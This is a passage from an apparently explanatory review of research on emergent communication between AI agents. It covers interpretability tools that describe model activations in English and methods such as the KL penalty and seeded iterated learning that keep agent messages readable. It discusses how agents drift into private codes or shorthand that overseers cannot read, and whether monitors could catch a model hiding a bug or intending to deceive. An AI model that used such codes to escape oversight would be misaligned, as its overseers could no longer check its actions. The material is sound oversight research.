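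The method works only if people have played the same game and the probabilities of the different situations are known. It can also translate messages only into phrases that people used. If a message means "the larger number in position 12", the program will still return the nearest English phrase, and a reader who sees only that phrase won't know how poor the match is. Researchers should therefore publish the divergence along with the translation.

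### English descriptions of activations

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, described earlier, also consist of a speaker and a listener. The verbaliser describes an activation (the numbers inside a language model at one point in a text), and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after initial training on summaries, and 60% to 80% by the end of training. The verbaliser's descriptions are in English, so they seem to need no translation.

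The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

They also tested a description by editing it. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the rabbit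 in the description corresponded to something the model was using. It does not show that the rest of the description, which also mentioned someone painting in a white jacket, was accurate.

Such invented details are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but can be wrong about specifics. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

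Under the relabelling argument, a high reconstruction score does not show which claims to believe, since a pair that consistently swapped "Python" and "JavaScript" would score just as well. Such a swap is unlikely because training starts from English summaries. Denamganaï allows that good reconstruction and accurate descriptions may go together in practice, but argues that no score guarantees it.

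The training also never requires a description to rule out a false alternative, and it penalises the verbaliser little for a wrong detail that the reconstructor can do without. Denamganaï cites an audit by Dingeto that reversed one claim in a description at a time. This made the reconstruction noticeably worse, by the audit's standard, for only about 2% of the main claims.

### Telling a true account from a false one

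Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. He used publicly released systems for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and just under 100 real chatbot conversations for each. For every conversation, another language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's request. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims in each version. In one case, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a time-travelling one.

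A judge, also a language model, read the description of one activation from the end of the conversation and chose the account that it supported. The score was the proportion of false accounts that the true one beat, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. But edited sentences can sound slightly odd, which might give them away. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test using descriptions from the wrong conversations. The score in that test is the floor, and the gain is how far the right description moves the judge from the floor towards a perfect score:

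gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With the descriptions for Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. He also ran an easier test, in which the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. The table shows the judge's gains for Qwen.

| What the judge read | Finding the right conversation | Rejecting close false accounts | Same, with the true account reworded |
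|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the activation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Transcript of the conversation | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

Denamganaï tried several other ways of reading the descriptions and activations. Nearly all of them were good at identifying the right conversation, with gains of 58% to 74%, but none were good at distinguishing the true account from similar false ones. For Gemma, the judge gained about 25% from the descriptions, twice as much as for Qwen but far less than from the transcript.

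Some of the other methods used the reconstructor's numbers to compare accounts with the description or the activation. For Qwen, they gained about 18% against close false accounts. But when Denamganaï reworded the true account, their gains fell to 7% or less, which was not distinguishable from zero, so they had apparently been matching the original wording.

The comparison slightly favors the transcript, because Denamganaï had removed false accounts that a judge with the transcript failed to reject. The transcript also has an inherent advantage on questions about what a conversation contains. The activation is computed from the conversation and the description from the activation, so neither can contain more information about the conversation than the transcript does. The gap is still strikingly large. Even a small model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the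 transcript, so the facts were not hard to find.

Overseers can read the transcript to learn what a conversation was about. They want activations to show what the transcript leaves out, so Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could tell if a hint had caused a model's answer or merely agreed with it. He gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier.

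The activations contained the information. A probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, could often tell the two cases apart. Given one example of each, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma on one set of questions. But none of the descriptions from just before the answer mentioned a hint, and readers of the descriptions gained at most 8%. Descriptions from the end of the hint echoed its content, but in the same way whether or not the hint had changed the answer.

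### Reading what a trained pair writes

A private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor does not explain these failures. In a comparison with outside readers, Denamganaï found signs of such a code only in Gemma's system, but readers of Qwen's descriptions were even worse than readers of Gemma's at rejecting false accounts.

Another experiment tested whether the reconstruction itself relied on private conventions. An outside model rewrote 60 descriptions without changing their meaning, and the reconstructor processed the new versions. Denamganaï measured how much worse the reconstructions became, on a scale where 1 is as bad as describing a different activation. The typical rewrite scored 0.02, while shuffling the words of the original scored 0.15. Any private convention therefore had more to do with word order than with unusual word meanings. But one rewrite in twenty scored above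 0.25, and these could not be identified from the text.

Training in pairs is not the whole problem either. An Activation Oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. It learns from questions with known answers, without a reconstructor. When Denamganaï gave the judge an oracle's description of Gemma's activations, the judge gained 19%, no better than with the autoencoder. He only asked the oracle to "Describe this text", so a more specific question might have worked better.

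The evidence covers two fairly small models with one released system each, and Anthropic's systems for Claude may be more accurate. Even so, it shows that developers of such a tool should report more than the reconstruction score. They should also test whether readers who took no part in the training can use the descriptions to choose between accounts that differ in one important detail. With the description "a user wants help with code", a reader could pick out the right conversation from among recipes and poems, but couldn't tell whether the model was fixing a bug or hiding one.

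Until a tool passes such tests, its descriptions are best treated as leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, checking their case studies with other methods. They also found that automated auditors with access to the descriptions were better at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. This is compatible with Denamganaï's results, because a roughly correct lead can be useful if someone follows it up.

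The claims that matter most to an overseer are the hardest to check. Denamganaï could check what a hint had done by asking the same question without it. There is no comparable way to check a claim that a model intends to deceive its user.

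## Methods for keeping learned communication readable

If agents' messages stay readable, nobody has to translate them. Most methods for keeping them readable work during training. The standard one for language models is the KL penalty.

### What the KL penalty allows

For a given input, a speaker gives each possible message *m* a probability *p*(*m*). A reference model, usually a frozen copy of the speaker from before reward training, gives the same message the probability *p*₀(*m*). With the penalty, training maximises

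*J* = Σ *p*(*m*) *r*(*m*) − *β* Σ *p*(*m*) log [*p*(*m*) / *p*₀(*m*)]

where *r*(*m*) is the reward for the message and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is 0 if the speaker writes exactly as the reference model does and grows as the speaker favours messages that the reference model finds unlikely.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible speaker. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds the term *λ*(Σ *p*(*m*) − 1) to *J* and sets the slope for each message to zero:

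*r*(*m*) − *β* [log *p*(*m*) − log *p*₀(*m*) + 1] + *λ* = 0

Solving for log *p*(*m*) gives log *p*₀(*m*) + *r*(*m*)/*β* plus a constant that is the same for every message. The best speaker is therefore

*p*(*m*) = *p*₀(*m*) exp(*r*(*m*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This solution is unique, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

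Suppose the reference model gives an English sentence a probability of 0.2 and a string in a private code a probability of 0.000001. The sentence earns a reward of 0.8 and the code earns 1.0, perhaps because the listener misreads English now and then. *Z* cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

*p*(code) / *p*(English) = (0.000001 / 0.2) × exp(0.2/*β*)

The code starts out 200,000 times less likely than the sentence. The two become equally likely when exp(0.2/*β*) reaches 200,000, at *β* = 0.2 / ln 200,000 ≈ 0.016. The change around this point is abrupt. At *β* = 0.02, the speaker uses the code about once for every nine uses of the sentence. At *β* = 0.01, it uses the code about 2,400 times as often as the sentence.

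The penalty is most useful when the code has no advantage over English, as in the relabelling argument. With equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel and the best speaker keeps the reference model's proportions, however small *β* is. But this only helps if the reference model favours English. *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a well-known training method, is the special case in which the reference gives every option the same probability. Such a reference does not favour English, so the relabelling problem returns.

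Updating the reference model also weakens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum and the result becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies each probability by exp(*r*(*m*)/*β*) again. After *k* rounds, the speaker is the same as if it had trained once with a penalty of *β*/*k*. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 would make the code very rare in a single round, but the code would overtake English in the seventh. DeepSeek replaced its reference about 25 times while training R1-Zero. (Its coefficient of 0.001 is not directly comparable with these numbers, because its method rescales the rewards.)

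### Fluent messages that escape the penalty

The penalty discourages a sentence with a swapped meaning much less than a garbled string. In the example of the speaker that wrote "bus" for a pond, suppose the reference model also receives the picture and gives the sentence with "pond" a probability of 0.2 and the sentence with "bus" a probability of 0.001. If the rewards are again 0.8 and 1.0, the false sentence becomes more likely than the true one once *β* falls below 0.2 / ln 200 ≈ 0.038. With *β* at 0.03, the speaker would write "bus" about four times as often as "pond", although the same penalty would limit the garbled code to about one use for every 250 of the true sentence. If the reference model doesn't receive the picture, it may give "bus" the same probability as "pond", and the swap then adds no penalty.

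The penalty does not prevent some forms of pragmatic drift. "A girl is feeding a duck" is true of both the pond picture and the farmyard picture, so the reference model may give it a probability of 0.2 for each. If the speaker and listener reserve the sentence for the pond, the penalty is the same as for any other sentence with that probability, because the formula does not depend on how the listener interprets the message. In the game with cartoon scenes, the speaker with a KL penalty still did better with its training partner than with people.

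### Human examples before self-play

Before large language models became common, researchers tried several other ways to keep small networks using a human language. Many combined imitation of human examples with self-play. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested which should come first. Their goal was to train a listener that could understand an expert speaker of a target language. In one game, the speaker described objects with six properties, each with ten possible values, and the target language had a separate word for every value. In another, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener had to pick it out from ten.

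Learning from examples before self-play worked better in both games. A smaller experiment with ten words and ten values shows why. Examples of four words leave 6! = 720 ways to match the other six words to the remaining values, compared with 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match all ten. Self-play can then match the remaining six, though it may not choose the matches that the target language uses. If self-play comes first, the agents settle on one of the 3.6 million codes, and the examples later correct four words without changing the others. Two words can then end up with the same meaning, as happened in the experiment.

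The researchers also gave invented languages an unrealistic advantage by building 50 codes with the same structure as the target language, differing only in word order and in which word stood for which value. To reach 95% accuracy, an agent that learned from these codes before seeing real examples still needed three times as many examples as one that followed the better training order.

In the photograph game, agents did much better when they alternated between self-play and training on examples than when they did one pass of each. Their results with the expert usually fell after a period of self-play and recovered with the next set of examples. Freezing the speaker during self-play, much as Facebook had frozen one of its two negotiators, helped slightly.

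The mixture can still fail later. When Lu and colleagues used it in the translation game, the quality of the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the task score. Around the time of the collapse, the updates from the examples and the task began to push the speaker's parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suspect the updates conflicted because the examples came from talks while the game used photograph captions, but they don't know exactly how the conflict caused the drift.

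### Seeded iterated learning

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* adapts the practice of handing a language down to new learners. The researchers make a teacher by copying the current speaker, called the student. They train the teacher on the task for a limited time, during which its language may start to drift. The teacher then writes its most likely message for each of many inputs, and the student learns to imitate these messages. Finally, the listener adapts to the student, and the cycle repeats.

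The student never trains on the reward directly. It imitates the teacher for only a limited number of steps, so it should learn the teacher's regular habits more readily than its oddities. Consistent with this, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's after most rounds of imitation. If the teacher trained too briefly, the constant imitation disrupted learning, and if it trained too long, it had already drifted.

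The table compares this method with others in the translation game, where a French agent writes English for a German agent. The scores are changes in BLEU.

| Training | Change in German | Effect on English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the German agent learns | +5.3 | Unchanged |
| Task reward alone | +11.3 | Falls by 10.2 |
| Mixed with examples, weight 0.1 | +11.8 | Drifts |
| Mixed with examples, weight 1 | +11.7 | Drift stops |
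| Mixed with examples, weight 5 | +9.0 | Drift stops |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Preserved |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German without sacrificing the English, but it did more for the English text's fluency than for its meaning. The text's negative log probability, which is lower for more fluent text, fell by 11%, while another model's ability to find the right photograph from the text stayed the same. The agents also still drifted on rare words.

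The protection lasted only while the method was running. When the researchers switched to ordinary reward training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English quickly deteriorated while the German kept improving. Lu and colleagues later added human examples to the teacher's training. This combination avoided the late collapse and produced the best English of the methods they compared. The mixture of examples and self-play was still better at predicting human-written sentences.

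### Training on many tasks

Semantic drift can begin because a speaker is bad at its job. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a game in which the speaker sees a shape and says "push red" or "push blue", and the listener pushes a button. Let *s* be the probability that the speaker names the right button and *l* the probability that the listener pushes the button it names. They succeed if both do their part, or if both get it wrong:

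success = *s* *l* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *l*)

Let *s* be the probability that the speaker names the right button, and *l* the probability that the listener follows the instruction. Training raises *l* when *s* is above 1/2 and lowers it when *s* is below 1/2, and *l* affects *s* in the same way. If *s* + *l* starts below 1, both end at 0. Suppose the listener follows instructions 60% of the time but the speaker names the right button only 30% of the time. The listener does better by disobeying, so the pair end up succeeding every time with "push red" meaning "push blue".

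The remedy is to add a second task, in which each shape calls for the other button, and a second speaker that starts out identical to the first. The habits that make the first speaker wrong 70% of the time make the second one right 70% of the time, so their effects on the listener cancel out at first. Meanwhile, both speakers adapt to a listener that usually presses the button they name. They soon name the right button more often, which strengthens the ordinary meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that drift can't happen in this game if the listener's probability of pressing the named button starts above 1/2. The proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each and two tasks that are exact opposites.

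The researchers also tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. An instructor network chose one of 500 instructions written by people, such as "attack with dragon", and an executor network controlled the units. Both networks first learned from human games and then trained on whether they won or lost. Structural drift was impossible because the instructions were fixed, but their meanings still changed. Executors sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, and because spearmen were slightly stronger, the mistake helped them win.

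For multitask training, the researchers used three versions of the game that differed in which units were strong against which. They trained a single executor with a separate instructor for each version. The table shows the share of games won under the original rules. The imitation instructor had learned only from people, so it used the instructions with their ordinary meanings.

| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the imitation instructor |
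|---|---|---|
| One version | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The executor trained on three versions of the game played three times as many games in total as the one in the first row, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Compared with the second row, the multitask executor scored ten points lower with the familiar instructor and only 1.5 points higher with the imitation instructor. With instructors from versions of the game it had never played, it scored two to four points higher. Multitask training also reduced the tendency to build the wrong unit by about a third, but a good deal of drift remained.

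### What has carried over to language models

Two of these ideas are part of the usual recipe for training language models. Developers start from human text and use a KL penalty to limit how far the reward can move the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people are predicted to prefer. The penalty usually measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version, saved after it learned from examples of good responses. This preserves fluent language and keeps the model close to the kinds of text on which the predictions are reliable.

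Because of this second purpose, a penalty may be strong enough for its developers but too weak to guarantee readability. Developers choose *β* to get good responses, and a private code that earns more reward may not look like a problem in their tests. DeepSeek's penalty, for example, did not stop R1-Zero from mixing languages.

Current models also train on many kinds of tasks, which might help keep their words' meanings stable for the reason Jacob and colleagues give. But the MiniRTS result came from small networks deliberately set up with several instructors and one executor, so it is weak evidence about a language model that writes and reads its own reasoning.

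### People as partners

A person can't play millions of games with a network and adapt as its language drifts. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to an invented language when one of its two speakers is a person. The researchers gave random labels, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", to 27 pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. Participants learned 15 of the labels and then played a referential game, choosing among four pictures each time. The study compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. The model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, had fixed weights and learned from a list of labels in its input, which the researchers updated during the game.

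By the last round, pairs of people chose correctly 80% of the time and mixed pairs of a person and a model 66%, where guessing would give 25%. Pairs of models often used the same label for several pictures. Only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people, and their labels were longer. Mixed pairs were closer to pairs of people in both the uniqueness and the length of their labels. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed the researchers' claim that their partner was human.

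So the model adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model. But "human-like" refers to the length and variety of the labels, and a stranger would still have to learn what they meant. For example, one pair of people used "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The sessions lasted only about 70 minutes. A person also can't take part in every exchange between agents that send thousands of messages a day.

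Training with simulated partners can sometimes prepare a model to communicate with people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2026) trained models in repeated referential games with each other, rewarding success and penalizing long messages. The models then played with people, using photographs and tangrams (figures made from simple geometric shapes). Over the games, their messages became up to 41% shorter while success rose by 15%. Neither the reward for success nor the penalty for length was enough by itself. The human listeners could follow the short messages because they had seen the longer ones, which an overseer reading only the last round would not have seen.

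### Words tied to sensor data

Zhang Jiaxin, describing the work of the Brussels and Namur researchers in *Computational Linguistics*, points out that human language grew out of human senses and may be poorly suited to distances from a laser scanner or readings from a chemical sensor. The researchers' agents instead invent words, adjust the concepts behind them and keep what works in conversation. Each concept has a prototype, which people can trace back to the sensor data.

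Suppose an agent that analyses wine has invented the word "bado", whose prototype is about 13% alcohol with low acidity. An engineer can look up those values to see what the word means. A neural speaker's symbol has no such entry, so the engineer has to infer its meaning from how the agents use it.

Two agents can mean different things by the same word, even when each has a prototype for it. Two sensors of the same type can give different readings, so "bado" could correspond to 13% alcohol for one agent and 13.5% for another. The agents may still communicate successfully if no wine falls between those values. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, report that an earlier method from the same two universities coped with noisy, defective and uncalibrated sensors. Tolerating these differences makes the language more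 robust, but an engineer may need to check each agent's dictionary separately.

The method suits words for things that sensors can measure. It is much less clear what the prototype would be for messages such as "wait until the reviewer has left" or "this result is probably wrong", which are the kind that overseers of language-model agents care about most.

### What readability costs

The translation game gives little reason to think that readable messages must hurt performance. Seeded iterated learning beat unrestricted training by 1.3 points of German BLEU while keeping the English intact. With the mixed method, a moderate weight on human examples stopped the drift with almost no loss in performance, but a heavy weight lowered the score by several points. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language left mathematics results about the same and made coding slightly worse.

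Di Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, reports a much larger loss of efficiency from using a readable code. Two agents on a five-by-five grid had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each could see its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and each sent one of four symbols at every step. Agents that developed their own code took 28.7 steps on average. Agents that had to use the symbols to show their direction from the treasure took 43.2, or 50.5% more. Di Zhang takes this as evidence that the agents' "thought" does not have the form of a language.

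The result is very weak evidence about how much using human language hurts performance. The imposed code was a rule with four symbols, and the agents started without knowing what any of them meant. They also did not need messages for this task, because both agents could walk to the treasure and wait there. That takes at most eight moves on such a grid, plus a few for the random moves that the training method adds. Both groups were far slower than that after 500 games, so they had not learned the task well, and the gap between them may reflect how the symbols affected early learning. The experiment had no group without messages to check this.

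The paper also reports that the agents' own code carried 2.6 bits per symbol, which is impossible because a choice among four symbols can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Since two of the symbols made up 77% of those sent, the true figure can't have been above about 1.8 bits.

A better test would start with agents that are fluent in English, let one group's language drift while keeping the other's readable, and train both for the same amount of time. The translation game comes closest, but its agents were small and exchanged single sentences. Keeping communication readable could take more time and money for large models that work together for days, because every extra word adds to both.

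### Shorthand that forms after training

The KL penalty, human examples, seeded iterated learning and multitask training all work by changing an agent's weights. They can produce an agent that begins in plain English, but they have no further effect on what it learns to do once it is in use. GlossoGen's agents also began in plain English, and they abandoned it when they had a reason to save time and a chance to agree on something shorter.

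The KL penalty would miss most of the shorthand in long training conversations between agents, because the reference model would be given the same conversation as the speaker. Its probabilities would be *p*₀(*m* | *x*, *h*), where *h* is everything said so far. The first mention of "cold read" might be very unlikely under the reference model, but after a definition and a dozen uses, the model would assign the phrase a high probability, and the penalty for repeating it would be almost zero. A developer could hide the earlier messages from the reference model, but this would also penalize ordinary phrases that refer back to them, such as "the second option".

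Human partners can influence shorthand as it forms by asking what a phrase means or failing to act on it, but only if they stay in the conversation. With prototypes linked to sensor data, agents could still invent words, and each new word would come with an entry that people could inspect. Language-model agents have no such dictionary unless someone makes them keep one.

Operators therefore need measures that work during use. They could test whether a new agent that has not seen the earlier messages can carry out the latest instruction. They could also have a separate model rewrite every message in plain English before delivering it, so that the agents never see each other's abbreviations. The rewriting model would need to reject phrases it couldn't interpret, because otherwise it might guess. Both measures would take time and computation, and the new agent would be a good substitute for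 a human reader only if it were bad at guessing what unclear messages mean.

### Translation or human language

The case for letting machines use their own protocols is strongest when the messages have a narrow purpose. A laser scanner does not need sentences to report distances, and using them could make the reports less precise. For such messages, engineers can also list the possible situations in advance, check each word against the sensor data and change a message to see what the receiver does. The editor's note to Zhang Jiaxin's article supports such protocols for vehicles and robots, provided that people can still understand, intervene in and correct the communication.

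Letting agents invent a language and translating it into English later is much riskier when the agents make plans or give reasons. Nobody can list everything they might say, and a translator may offer the nearest English phrase for a message that has no good equivalent. Lowe and colleagues' results also count against this approach, since their agents learned the target language more easily when they started from human examples.

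Requiring human language also has a weakness, because fluent text can make people less careful. An overseer who sees "@D8fB" knows that it needs explaining, but may not notice that an executor builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen, because the log is readable. A rule that agents must write English would therefore need tests of whether the words keep their ordinary meanings, such as pairing each agent with a partner it did not train with.

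On present evidence, human language is the better default for open-ended work. The measured losses from using it are small, and the one study that reports a large loss did not test human language. A developer who wants to use a faster protocol instead should have to show that a translation lets outsiders predict what the receiving agent will do.
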